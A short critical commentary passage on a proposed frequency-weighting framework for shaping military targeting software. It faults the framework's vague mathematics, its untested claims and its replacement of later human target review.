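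The fullest version, Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), puts much more weight on design, moving authority from real-time decisions to the "design and calibration of decision environments". The two researchers describe the software's activity as a spectrum, A(*f*), in which lasting aims such as the commander's intent have low frequencies and quick reactions to events have high ones. A weighting function, W(*f*), strengthens or weakens each part, as an equaliser adjusts bass and treble, and the result is the system's actual behaviour, S(*f*).

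The mathematics is closer to a metaphor than a working method. The article doesn't explain how to measure the frequency of a targeting decision or how to choose the weights. It defines S(*f*) as the system's behaviour in the text but as supervisory constraints in the diagram's caption. It reports no tests of whether commanders can express their intentions this way, or of how many wrong targets the limits would stop.

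Early limits work best alongside a review of individual targets, as in the 2025 version. A commander who sets rules in January can't know that a bus company will move into a military compound in March. If the rules replace the later review, nobody is responsible for checking for such changes.
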